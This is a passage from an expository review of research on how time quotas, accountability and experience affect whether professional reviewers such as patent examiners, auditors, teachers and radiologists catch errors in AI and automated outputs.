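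The auditor's 20 hours may also be a small part of the total loss from a missed error. If investors and lenders lose the equivalent of 2,000 hours, the original check is worth 20 hours to them. Skipping it to save 13 minutes is sensible for the auditor, even though it is a very poor choice for the people who rely on the accounts.

A quota makes each minute of a reviewer's time more valuable. If an auditor is behind schedule and each extra minute matters as much as two normally would, the 10-minute check counts as 20 minutes and is no longer worth doing, even with the old tool. But a one-minute glance that finds 10% of errors is still worth doing, because its benefit is worth 2.4 minutes and it counts as only two. Reviewers under pressure may therefore glance at outputs rather than skip them, and the file will record a check either way.

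Few reviewers know a tool's error rate, and many care about being right even when a mistake would have no consequences for them, so the rule is more useful for predicting how behavior changes than how many minutes a reviewer will spend. An employer can make the check quicker, relax the quota, or raise L by holding reviewers accountable.

### Fewer hours and more patents

The US patent office gives examiners a target number of hours per application, based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. It divides the hours for a grade 12 examiner by a "position factor" that rises with seniority. The table combines these factors with hours for two fields from *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014).

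| Pay grade | Position factor | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.70 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 17.3 | 39.5 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 13.8 | 31.6 |
| 14 | 1.35 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

A patent examiner promoted from grade 7 to grade 14 gets about half the time for the same application. Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to study how having less time affects working examiners. They followed individual examiners through 1.4 million applications that the office decided by July 2012. Because assignment within an art unit is roughly random, an examiner should not get easier applications after a promotion.

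As examiners got less time, they searched less for prior art and made fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long because the examiner has to combine several documents. Their grant rate, adjusted for years of experience, rose by 9 to 19 percentage points between grades 7 and 14. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if all examiners had as much time as those at grade 7.

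By law, an examiner who cannot give a reason for rejecting a patent application must grant the patent, so a search that ends too early favors the applicant.

Promotion to the highest grades also gives examiners the authority to sign their own decisions, so they might grant more patents because nobody reviews their work, rather than because they have less time. Promotions at lower grades reduce the hours allotted without changing that authority, which helps separate the two explanations.

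It is harder to show that the additional patents are mistakes, because junior examiners might reject too many good applications and then improve. But patents granted after an examiner's promotion were less likely to be renewed or cited, which suggests that the additional ones were of lower quality. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) later published the research in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*.

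Stronger evidence comes from *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), which compared American and European patent decisions on the same drug inventions. It looked at "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or how patients take it. After a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European Patent Office also allowed fell by roughly 10 percentage points. Patents on active ingredients, which are easier to search for, showed no such drop. When the American office gave all examiners two more hours per application in 2010, the quality of secondary patents rose, although examiners' grades had not changed.

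The effect of promotion was also weaker when the American examiner could have seen the European office's search report. Another examiner's search seems to make up for some of the lost time. A good AI search might do the same, unless examiners looked no further than its results.

Frakes and Wasserman estimated what would happen if patent examiners had 50% more time for one year's secondary drug applications. The savings on lawsuits alone would exceed the cost of the extra hours. Cheaper generic versions of approved drugs would also arrive earlier, by a combined 16.9 years. Patients would gain far more than the patent office spent, but companies might develop fewer new drugs if they expected less time without competition, which could offset that gain.

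### Audit time budgets

Audit firms budget hours for each part of an audit. An auditor who runs over may have to explain why, or may work the extra hours without recording them. Auditors can also stay within the budget by marking a procedure as complete without finishing it, which accounting researchers call premature sign-off. Auditors have admitted to this in surveys for decades.

Such surveys can show that the practice exists, but not how many misstatements go undetected because of it, and auditors may under-report it. AI could make the practice harder to detect, because a working paper that would have been left blank can now contain a plausible summary that nobody has compared with the contracts.

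### The patent office raises its target

The US patent office (USPTO) measures examiners' output in "counts". Its *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) explains that each application is normally worth two counts, with the most credit given for the first written decision. To score an examiner, the office converts this credit into hours and divides it by the hours the examiner spent on applications. An examiner who earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of work scores 105%. An extra hour of searching earns no credit by itself, so it lowers the score.

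From October 2025, a "fully successful" rating requires 100% of the production target instead of 95%. A score below 90%, rather than 88%, is now unacceptable. Production counts for 40% of an examiner's overall rating instead of 30%. The office also raised the position factor for grade 15 from 1.35 to 1.45.

Suppose an application is allotted 27 hours at grade 12. A grade 15 examiner could previously spend about 21 hours on it and still be rated fully successful (27 / 1.35 / 0.95). The limit is now 18.6 hours (27 / 1.45), so the examiner has lost almost two and a half hours, or 12%. Examiners at other grades have lost 5%.

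Some time allowances also changed. Examiners used to get an extra hour to consider 10 or more pages of an applicant's list of known documents, and now get it only if the list contains at least 50 documents. They also get one hour to interview the applicant in each round of examination, and need a supervisor's approval for more. The law firm Snell & Wilmer (2026) reports that the office has since stressed that second interviews remain available.

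However, the office raised the weight of quality from 30% to 40% and cut the weight of meeting deadlines from 30% to 10%. Supervisors must now do at least four in-depth reviews per examiner each quarter, up from two, and must look at every first decision by senior examiners before it goes out. These reviews could catch weak reasoning, but they are less likely to catch a missing document unless the supervisor repeats the search.

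The changes affect nearly 9,000 examiners, according to the lawyers Datta and Shinbashi (2026). In the week the changes took effect, Robertson (2025) reported in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* that some examiners expected quality to slip. The examiners had lost their union rights the month before, which made it easier for the office to impose the changes, according to the patent law blog Patently-O (2025).

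### Automated advice against the clock

The patent studies cover years before examiners had Similarity Search, so they can't show how quotas affect reliance on AI. Experiments can vary the time limit while people receive automated advice, but most test members of the public and set limits of seconds.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to professional review. In it, 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. For half of the images, they had only 10 seconds each. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

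After wrong AI advice, participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) without time pressure and in the same number with it. But these wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Participants also moved further towards the AI estimate under time pressure, with the average rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a variant of weight on advice that always falls between 0 and 1.

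The 280 estimates include those where the AI system was right, so the 7% does not measure how often participants accepted wrong outputs. Some participants might also have changed their answers after two weeks even if they had received no advice. The 19 cases per condition are too few to rule out a moderate effect of time pressure on how often people accept errors.

Time pressure had a clearer effect in one of two experiments reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Members of the public solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. The AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Countdown clocks on the screen created the time pressure. In the first experiment, each of the 159 participants worked both with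 and without the clocks. In the second, the researchers assigned 316 other people to work either with or without them. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI system when its recommendation was wrong or second-best.

| Experiment and timing of the advice | No clocks | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| First, advice shown at the start | 51% | 56% |
| First, advice shown after own answer | 37% | 42% |
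| Second, advice shown at the start | 41% | 59% |
| Second, advice shown after own answer | 36% | 44% |

Swaroop and colleagues found a reliable increase only in the second experiment, in which the advice came at the start. The first experiment may have missed an effect because people who had worked with the clocks kept working fast after the clocks were gone. If reviewers behave similarly, relaxing a quota might not restore their old checking habits right away.

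The effect of time pressure also depends on when it occurs. Swaroop and colleagues summarise earlier research by Cao and colleagues, in which people saw the advice only after giving a first answer. Less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance, but less time to reconsider usually reduced it, presumably because people kept the answer they already had.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 members of the public decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, gave an answer, and then saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after 2 seconds and 14.8% after 10 seconds. This was partly because they made more mistakes with less time, so the system's mostly correct verdicts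 differed from their answers more often.

Hua and colleagues found no reliable increase in how often participants accepted the system's errors when they had less time. When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced participants' accuracy by 44% with a 2-second limit, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. The system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

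Clearer information about automated advice may not solve the problem of time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants judged the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. More transparent advice helped them overall but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

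Automated advice can still help when time is short. In the second alien experiment, time pressure lowered average scores from 66% to 51% without AI, but only from 77% to 74% when participants received advice at the start, even though they followed more bad recommendations.

### Whether AI frees time for checking

Reviewers can use the time a tool saves to check its output only if their employer lets them keep that time. Suppose an AI search saves a grade 15 patent examiner two and a half hours on the 27-hour application. The higher target takes away almost exactly as much, so the examiner has no more time than before to look for documents the tool missed.

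The patent office raised its target while it was introducing AI tools, but did not give them as the reason. It said the changes were meant to promote accountability and timely, high-quality examination, and that the new grade 15 factor better matched those examiners' expertise. But in a statement about the shrinking backlog, USPTO director John Squires cited both AI tools and new hires as reasons for optimism. The timing alone doesn't establish whether the office expected the tools to make up for the lost hours.

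In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that productivity targets and the effort of checking make it rational for officials to accept a system's output. He also cites his own research, in which people who received direct answers came to rely on them more and later missed even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how targets affect officials.

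Researchers have measured how having less time per application affects patent examiners' searches and grants. They have also measured how countdown clocks affect reliance on AI, mostly among members of the public. The claim that production quotas make professional reviewers accept more wrong AI outputs is an inference from these two sets of findings. The two kinds of pressure differ because an examiner with 18 hours, unlike someone with 10 seconds, can choose which parts of the work to shorten.

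Researchers could test this inference by using the patent office's records to compare how searches changed in two grades of examiner. In October 2025 the office raised the position factor for grade 15 but not for grade 14, while the higher standard and the new reviews of first decisions applied to both. If grade 15 examiners cut back their own searches more than grade 14 examiners did, and cited a larger share of documents from the AI tool's list, the quota would be the likely cause. To find out whether they also missed more, researchers would have to repeat a sample of the searches with no time limit.

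## Whether accountability reduces deference

An employer that can't give reviewers more time can still hold them accountable for the errors they miss. In a flight simulation, accountability reduced students' errors but made no significant difference to professional pilots. There is less evidence about reviewers. Some experiments suggest that people who have to defend a decision prefer whichever choice is easiest to defend, which may be the one the tool recommends.

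### Answering for the method or for the result

Accountability means expecting to justify one's judgment to someone who may evaluate it. Wilkins's (2019) master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes it from responsibility, which is an obligation. The auditor with 200 leases is responsible for checking them even if nobody asks how she did it, and she is also accountable if she expects a partner to ask.

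An audit partner might ask an auditor how she checked that a lease runs for ten years, which is process accountability, or whether ten years is correct, which is outcome accountability. A ticked box may satisfy a partner who asks only about the process. A partner who looks only at the outcome may blame a careful auditor for bad luck, and can't judge her work without knowing the right answer.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in relatively simple tasks, but not in complex ones where the meaning of one cue depends on another. An auditor faces this kind of dependence with a lease amendment, which shortens the lease only if both parties signed it.

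*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a ten-month forecasting tournament in which researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Unlike forecasters, auditors often don't find out whether they were right, so they have less chance to learn from being accountable for outcomes.

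### Students who had to answer for their accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using the kind of flight simulation described earlier. They made some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or their tracking with the joystick. Another group was not accountable for any of these. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response times or tracking did not reduce these errors.

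This experiment is good evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias, because the researchers assigned who was accountable and for what. It also suggests that people put their effort into whatever they expect to be questioned about. A patent examiner who has to explain a low production score, but never a missed document, may not search any better for being accountable.

Wilkins points out that in earlier accountability research, the researcher was present and acted as an authority figure, whereas most people at work don't have a manager beside them. In his experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. He told half that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed reliably on three of 11 measures, including their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game tested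 how people cooperate with automation, not whether they check it for errors. Also, people who think nobody is recording their choices may behave differently for reasons other than accountability.

### Pilots who felt accountable

Professional pilots in this research also flew simulated flights in which the automated aids sometimes failed. The full results, published in 1998, showed no significant difference in performance between the pilots whom the researchers had made accountable and the others. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often against other instruments and made fewer errors.

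This second result is a correlation that the researchers found by looking back through the data. They could assign pilots to an accountability condition but could not control whether the pilots felt accountable. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check her instruments, without either causing the other. Checking everything could also lead a pilot to conclude afterwards that she must have felt accountable. Experience may matter too, since more experienced pilots made more omission errors (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*).

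This distinction is easy to miss in early accounts of the research. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported fewer errors among both students and pilots who "perceived themselves as accountable". Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) used the same phrase, but their title, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, suggests that accountability caused the improvement. The 2000 experiment with students is therefore the stronger evidence for a causal effect.

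Perhaps the pilots did not respond because they already felt accountable. An airline pilot answers to an employer, a regulator and the passengers, so a researcher's request for an explanation adds little. The same could be true of auditors, who sign their opinions and know that an inspector may read the file. If so, the students' improvement overstates what an employer could gain from making reviewers more accountable.

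The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. This is a problem whenever reviewers have to explain themselves afterwards. An auditor who stopped at page 3 of a lease could sincerely tell the partner that she had read the whole document.

### What the audience is known to want

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded from their research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it, and don't know what their audience believes. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and asks how they reached their judgment.

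The timing of accountability matters because people who have already decided tend to look for ways to defend the decision. Wilkins summarises an experiment in which Tetlock found that people who expected to justify themselves gave less weight to the first information they received. For reviewers, that information is often the tool's output. But if the auditor accepts the ten years and only then learns that the partner will question her, she may reread page 3 to support her answer instead of looking for an amendment.

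People who must justify their judgments may agree with their audience if they know its view. *The social context of accountability* describes an experiment in which 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected to account for their ratings, and half were told that a supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively. Accountable participants who knew the supervisor's view gave less favorable ratings than the other groups and were less accurate on one measure.

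Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite research in which auditors who expected a review gave more thorough justifications when they did not know the reviewer's views. In another study they cite, subordinates who knew whether their supervisor thought a client would survive tended to provide evidence that supported that view.

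If a firm has paid for an AI tool, approved it and praised it in training, an auditor may assume that the partner expects her to agree with it, even if no manager has commented on the case. Accountability to that partner could then increase deference to the tool.

People may also respond to accountability differently depending on their audience. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) studied staff who made predictions using research data. Accountability led research and account staff to give the data more weight, but creative staff to give it less. It also made people more confident, regardless of how accurate they were. If reviewers respond similarly, a partner can't treat a confident explanation as a sign that the reviewer has checked the tool properly.

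### Responsibility compared with a warning

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared telling people that they were responsible with telling them that the system could be wrong. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, acted as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated how suitable each was. The researchers had planted three errors in each set. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

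One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that errors might occur and that it was essential to check the dashboard's ratings. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasons afterwards. The requirement to answer questions made the third group accountable as well as responsible, and they learned of it before they saw any applicants.

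The warning about errors increased checking, but the message about responsibility did not, even though participants who received that message reported feeling more responsible. They averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 in the group with basic instructions. This is a reason to be careful with the correlation among the pilots, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

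Participants who checked more, by opening more of the detailed pages, chose more of the suitable applicants (correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second). But this is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show that checking improved their choices. The study's abstract lists more checking and a higher opinion of one's own decisions as benefits of the warning, but not better choices.

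Skitka found a similar pattern in the second flight experiment. Students told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they must verify them followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59. None of these approaches reduced omission errors.

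The warnings worked better, perhaps because reviewers learned from them what could be wrong, which they don't learn from a duty to check. An auditor who knows that the tool often misses amendments has a reason to read past page 3. If she knows only that she is responsible for the lease length, she may think it's enough to find the ten years on page 3.

### When following the tool is easier to defend

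The main objection to relying on accountability is that it can lead to defensive deference, which means following a tool because it would be easier to justify than overriding it. Suppose a reviewer thinks that an output has a probability p of being wrong. Let F be the blame for following a wrong output and O the blame for overriding a right one. Following the tool costs the reviewer p × F on average, and overriding it costs (1 − p) × O. A reviewer who wanted only to avoid blame would therefore override when

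p > O / (F + O)

If accepting a wrong output and overriding a right one bring equal blame, a reviewer trying to minimize blame overrides whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If overriding a right output brings four times as much blame, the reviewer overrides only when more than 80% sure that the output is wrong. Given 100 outputs that each have a 70% chance of being wrong, this reviewer would accept them all, including about 70 errors.

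Doubling the blame for both wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding a tool's output would not change how sure reviewers need to be before overriding it, but it would give them more reason to check. Accountability could therefore make reviewers check more and still bias their decisions. For example, requiring a written explanation only for overrides biases reviewers toward accepting the output.

Aghazadeh and colleagues provide some evidence of defensive deference among members of the public. They asked 410 people recruited online to estimate the value of a house as if they owned it. Some were deciding whether to sell it, and others were reporting its value on a business loan application. The researchers expected the loan applicants to feel more pressure to justify their figure, because a lender would examine it.

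Participants made a first estimate, then received a second from either an algorithm or an estate agent. The second estimate was always 6% below their own. Some participants also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were within $5,000 of the sale price. The table shows the average weight on advice in the groups that the paper compares directly to test the effect of this information.

| Adviser and purpose of the estimate | No accuracy rate given | 90% accuracy rate given |
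|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |

People who saw no accuracy rate gave the algorithm clearly more weight when a lender would see their figure. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that these people wanted to appear objective. Seeing the accuracy rate made people rely more on the agent in the loan application but not on the algorithm, perhaps because it also reminded them that the algorithm made mistakes.

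A further experiment supports the explanation about objectivity. In it, 101 people preparing a loan application chose either a person or an algorithm as their adviser. Of those told to give an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those told to give an accurate one, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07). On average, participants considered people more prone to bias and algorithms slightly more prone to error, so someone who wants to look unbiased might choose the adviser that seems more likely to be wrong.

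The main experiment is only indirect evidence of defensive deference. Participants relied more on the algorithm when applying for a loan than when selling a house, but the researchers had not predicted this. The two tasks also differ in many ways besides accountability, and participants reported only slightly more pressure to justify using the advice for the loan (3.82 compared with 3.44 on a seven-point scale). The advice depended only on each participant's own estimate, so giving it more weight was not necessarily a mistake, and the experiment can't show whether accountability makes people accept more wrong outputs.

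### When following the tool is harder to defend

Auditors may find it harder to defend work done by AI than work done by people. In *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, a paper presented at an accounting conference in 2022, people acting as jurors were more likely to find an auditor negligent when AI, rather than human auditors, had carried out an audit procedure. The effect was stronger for complex tasks, apparently because jurors considered the AI-based approach less trustworthy.

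An auditor who expects such jurors has a reason to distrust AI evidence even when it is good. Inspectors may have a similar effect. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite research by Cao, Duh and colleagues (2022) on auditors' use of data analytics as evidence that people discount algorithms' advice especially when the risk of inspection is high. Greater accountability could therefore increase the discounting that Commerford and colleagues found when an AI estimate contradicted the client's.

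However, the jurors compared audits by AI with audits by people, not auditors who followed a wrong AI output with auditors who overrode a correct one. If a tool flags a fraudulent contract and the auditor dismisses the flag, the client's investors could later show the court a record of the dismissed warning. They would have no such record if the tool had also missed the contract. This legal risk could make auditors reluctant to override the tool's warnings, even if using AI also makes a negligence verdict more likely.

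These findings are compatible if accountability pushes people towards what they expect their audience to accept. A homeowner may expect a lender to like an algorithm's objectivity, while an auditor may expect an inspector to question a new tool. But as AI becomes a normal part of audits and inspectors come to expect firms to use it, an auditor may find it harder to explain why she disagreed with a tool.

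### A test with working reviewers

In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments with teachers' scores, nobody had to answer for the decision. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes a follow-up in which they randomly assign some participants to learn beforehand that they will be accountable. The abstract describes this design but gives no results.

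The timing follows Lerner and Tetlock's advice, and the comparison could show whether accountability makes people less likely to follow a score that fits a stereotype. The comparison is less suited to measuring overreliance, because the original task had no correct answer and few participants followed the algorithm, which left little deference for accountability to reduce. The Dutch benefits scandal may also have made some of the civil servants in the original research feel accountable already.

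A more decisive experiment would give working auditors a file of AI outputs, some with planted errors, and vary which decisions they expect to justify. Before opening the file, the auditors would be told which decisions those were, but not what the person questioning them thought of the tool. The table shows the expected differences from auditors who have only their usual accountability.

| Decisions the auditor expects to justify | If accountability only makes auditors check more | If auditors only choose what is easier to defend |
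|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Fewer wrong outputs accepted | More outputs accepted, right and wrong |
| Acceptances | Fewer wrong outputs accepted | Fewer outputs accepted, right and wrong |
| A random sample of all decisions | Fewer wrong outputs accepted | Little change |

Both effects could occur together, so researchers would need to compare acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs across all groups. They should also record which documents auditors open. If auditors who must justify their overrides open more contracts but accept more wrong outputs, they are finding contrary evidence and choosing not to act on it.

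The experiment would need more auditors than most of the experiments described so far. Suppose accountability reduces the acceptance rate for wrong outputs from 40% to 30%, and each auditor sees ten wrong outputs. If decisions by the same auditor are moderately correlated (0.2), researchers would need about 100 auditors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three groups in the table and the comparison group would require about 400 auditors in total.

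The researchers could test defensive deference more directly by telling half of each group that the partner strongly supports the tool. If those auditors accepted more wrong outputs than colleagues who did not know the partner's opinion, accountability to a partner known to support the tool would be weakening their checks. The experiment would then need about 800 auditors, or fewer variations in which decisions they have to justify.

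## Experienced reviewers: too much reliance or too little

Working auditors gave sound evidence less weight when it came from an AI system, and restaurant inspectors overrode a ranking that was better than their own choices. But experienced radiologists have followed AI suggestions that were plainly wrong. Five radiology societies warn of both tendencies in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024). The same person can show both, resisting a tool on familiar cases and deferring to it on unfamiliar ones.

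### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The term algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with about 2,400 people. The participants were recruited at a university laboratory or online, and none was chosen for professional experience.

In the first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well past business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came close enough.

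People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies, so avoiding it tended to cost people money. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

This is narrower than a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human.

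In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 members of the public guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. Results were similar for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked other researchers to predict the outcome of one experiment, and they expected participants to rely more on advice from people.

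The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the algorithm's advice was almost exactly right. People who were said to appreciate the algorithm still moved less than halfway towards its estimate. They relied on it more than on human advice, but far less than its accuracy justified.

Another experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals who forecast regularly. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate. This result alone doesn't establish algorithm aversion, because experts may also discount advice from people.

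### Teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether professionals correct a wrong output that is in front of them. The participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece with an average of about 20 years' experience.

Each teacher saw one student exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. Some teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. Others saw an answer with only one correct part, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

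The table shows how far those marks were from the fair one, on average. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off.

| Proposed mark | Proposed by a colleague | Proposed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they thought the marks came from AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the error left after correction by 22%. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. For lenient marks, the small difference between the labels could be due to chance.

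However, the label explains only a little of the error. Teachers gave marks far from the fair mark even when a colleague had proposed the 5, although they could have worked out the fair mark from the list. They may have anchored on the 5 or disagreed with the researchers about what the work deserved. A group that saw no proposed mark would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Rigissa Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that harsh AI marks are more persuasive because people read strictness as competence. In the statistical analysis, the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the effect. But the teachers gave those ratings after marking the work, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when its mark was harsh, though the gap was smaller than for lenient marks. This makes it doubtful that they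 deferred because they thought the AI was the better grader.

Teachers also thought the AI was less fair and less accountable, and most did not want to use it for grading. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou says in Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026).

The effect did not vary reliably with teaching experience. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but some of these differences could be due to chance. An audit firm therefore can't assume that its most technically confident staff will catch more of an AI tool's mistakes.

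Teachers also corrected proposed marks less fully when the marks were too lenient than when they were too harsh, regardless of who had proposed them. A reviewer with the same habit would do more harm when an output wrongly clears someone, because that person won't complain.

### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a well-known experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

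| Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. However, the experiment compared different mammograms, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated the difficult ones unaided. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers.

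A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), had nine readers look for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in arteries) on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times both with and without AI. They seem to have resisted the false marks completely, but so few people took part that a single expert who was easier to sway could have changed the result.

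Experience may protect less against a tool's omissions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten mammography readers read 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% alone to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked only slightly less at these images, so most of the drop probably did not come from skipping them.

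The same readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whose images the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without the tool. The tool attached a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about something they would have found suspicious on their own.

Research on pilots also gives little reason to count on experience. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

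### Why the findings differ

The findings differ partly because participants saw the output at different points. Logg's participants had already made a guess, and people tend to stick to a number they have committed to. The teachers and Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion before they gave any answer. People solving the alien puzzles described earlier also followed fewer bad recommendations when they answered first.

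Reliance also depends on what people know about the tool's record. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every forecast, so they couldn't miss the model's errors. Dratsch's radiologists were first shown ten correct suggestions. Auditors and patent examiners seldom learn which outputs were wrong, so their position is more like the radiologists'. They may therefore lose confidence in a tool that makes frequent, obvious slips but keep trusting one that makes rarer, more serious errors.

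Skill helps if the reviewer can easily use it to test the output. A very experienced radiologist can look at a marked artery and recognise a harmless variation, and knowledge of a field can help someone correct a patent search. But the teachers had the skill and a list of the correct answers, and many still left part of the error in place.

The choice of measure can make the same person look too sceptical or too trusting. An auditor might value 100 properties, see a model's figures and then revise her own. She knows 80 of the properties well and moves her figure for each only 20% of the way to the model's. The other 20 are unusual, so she adopts the model's figures outright, even though the model does worse on unusual properties.

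| | Familiar properties | Unusual properties | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's figure right | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Model's figure wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Auditor's weight on advice | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 on average |

When the model is right, the auditor moves an average of only 31% of the way towards its figure, so an experimenter who measured this would correctly conclude that she underuses good advice. But she also adopts eight of the ten wrong figures, so an experimenter who had seeded those errors would also be correct to conclude that she overrelies on the model. Telling her to trust the model more would help with the familiar properties, but telling her to trust it less might help with the unusual ones.

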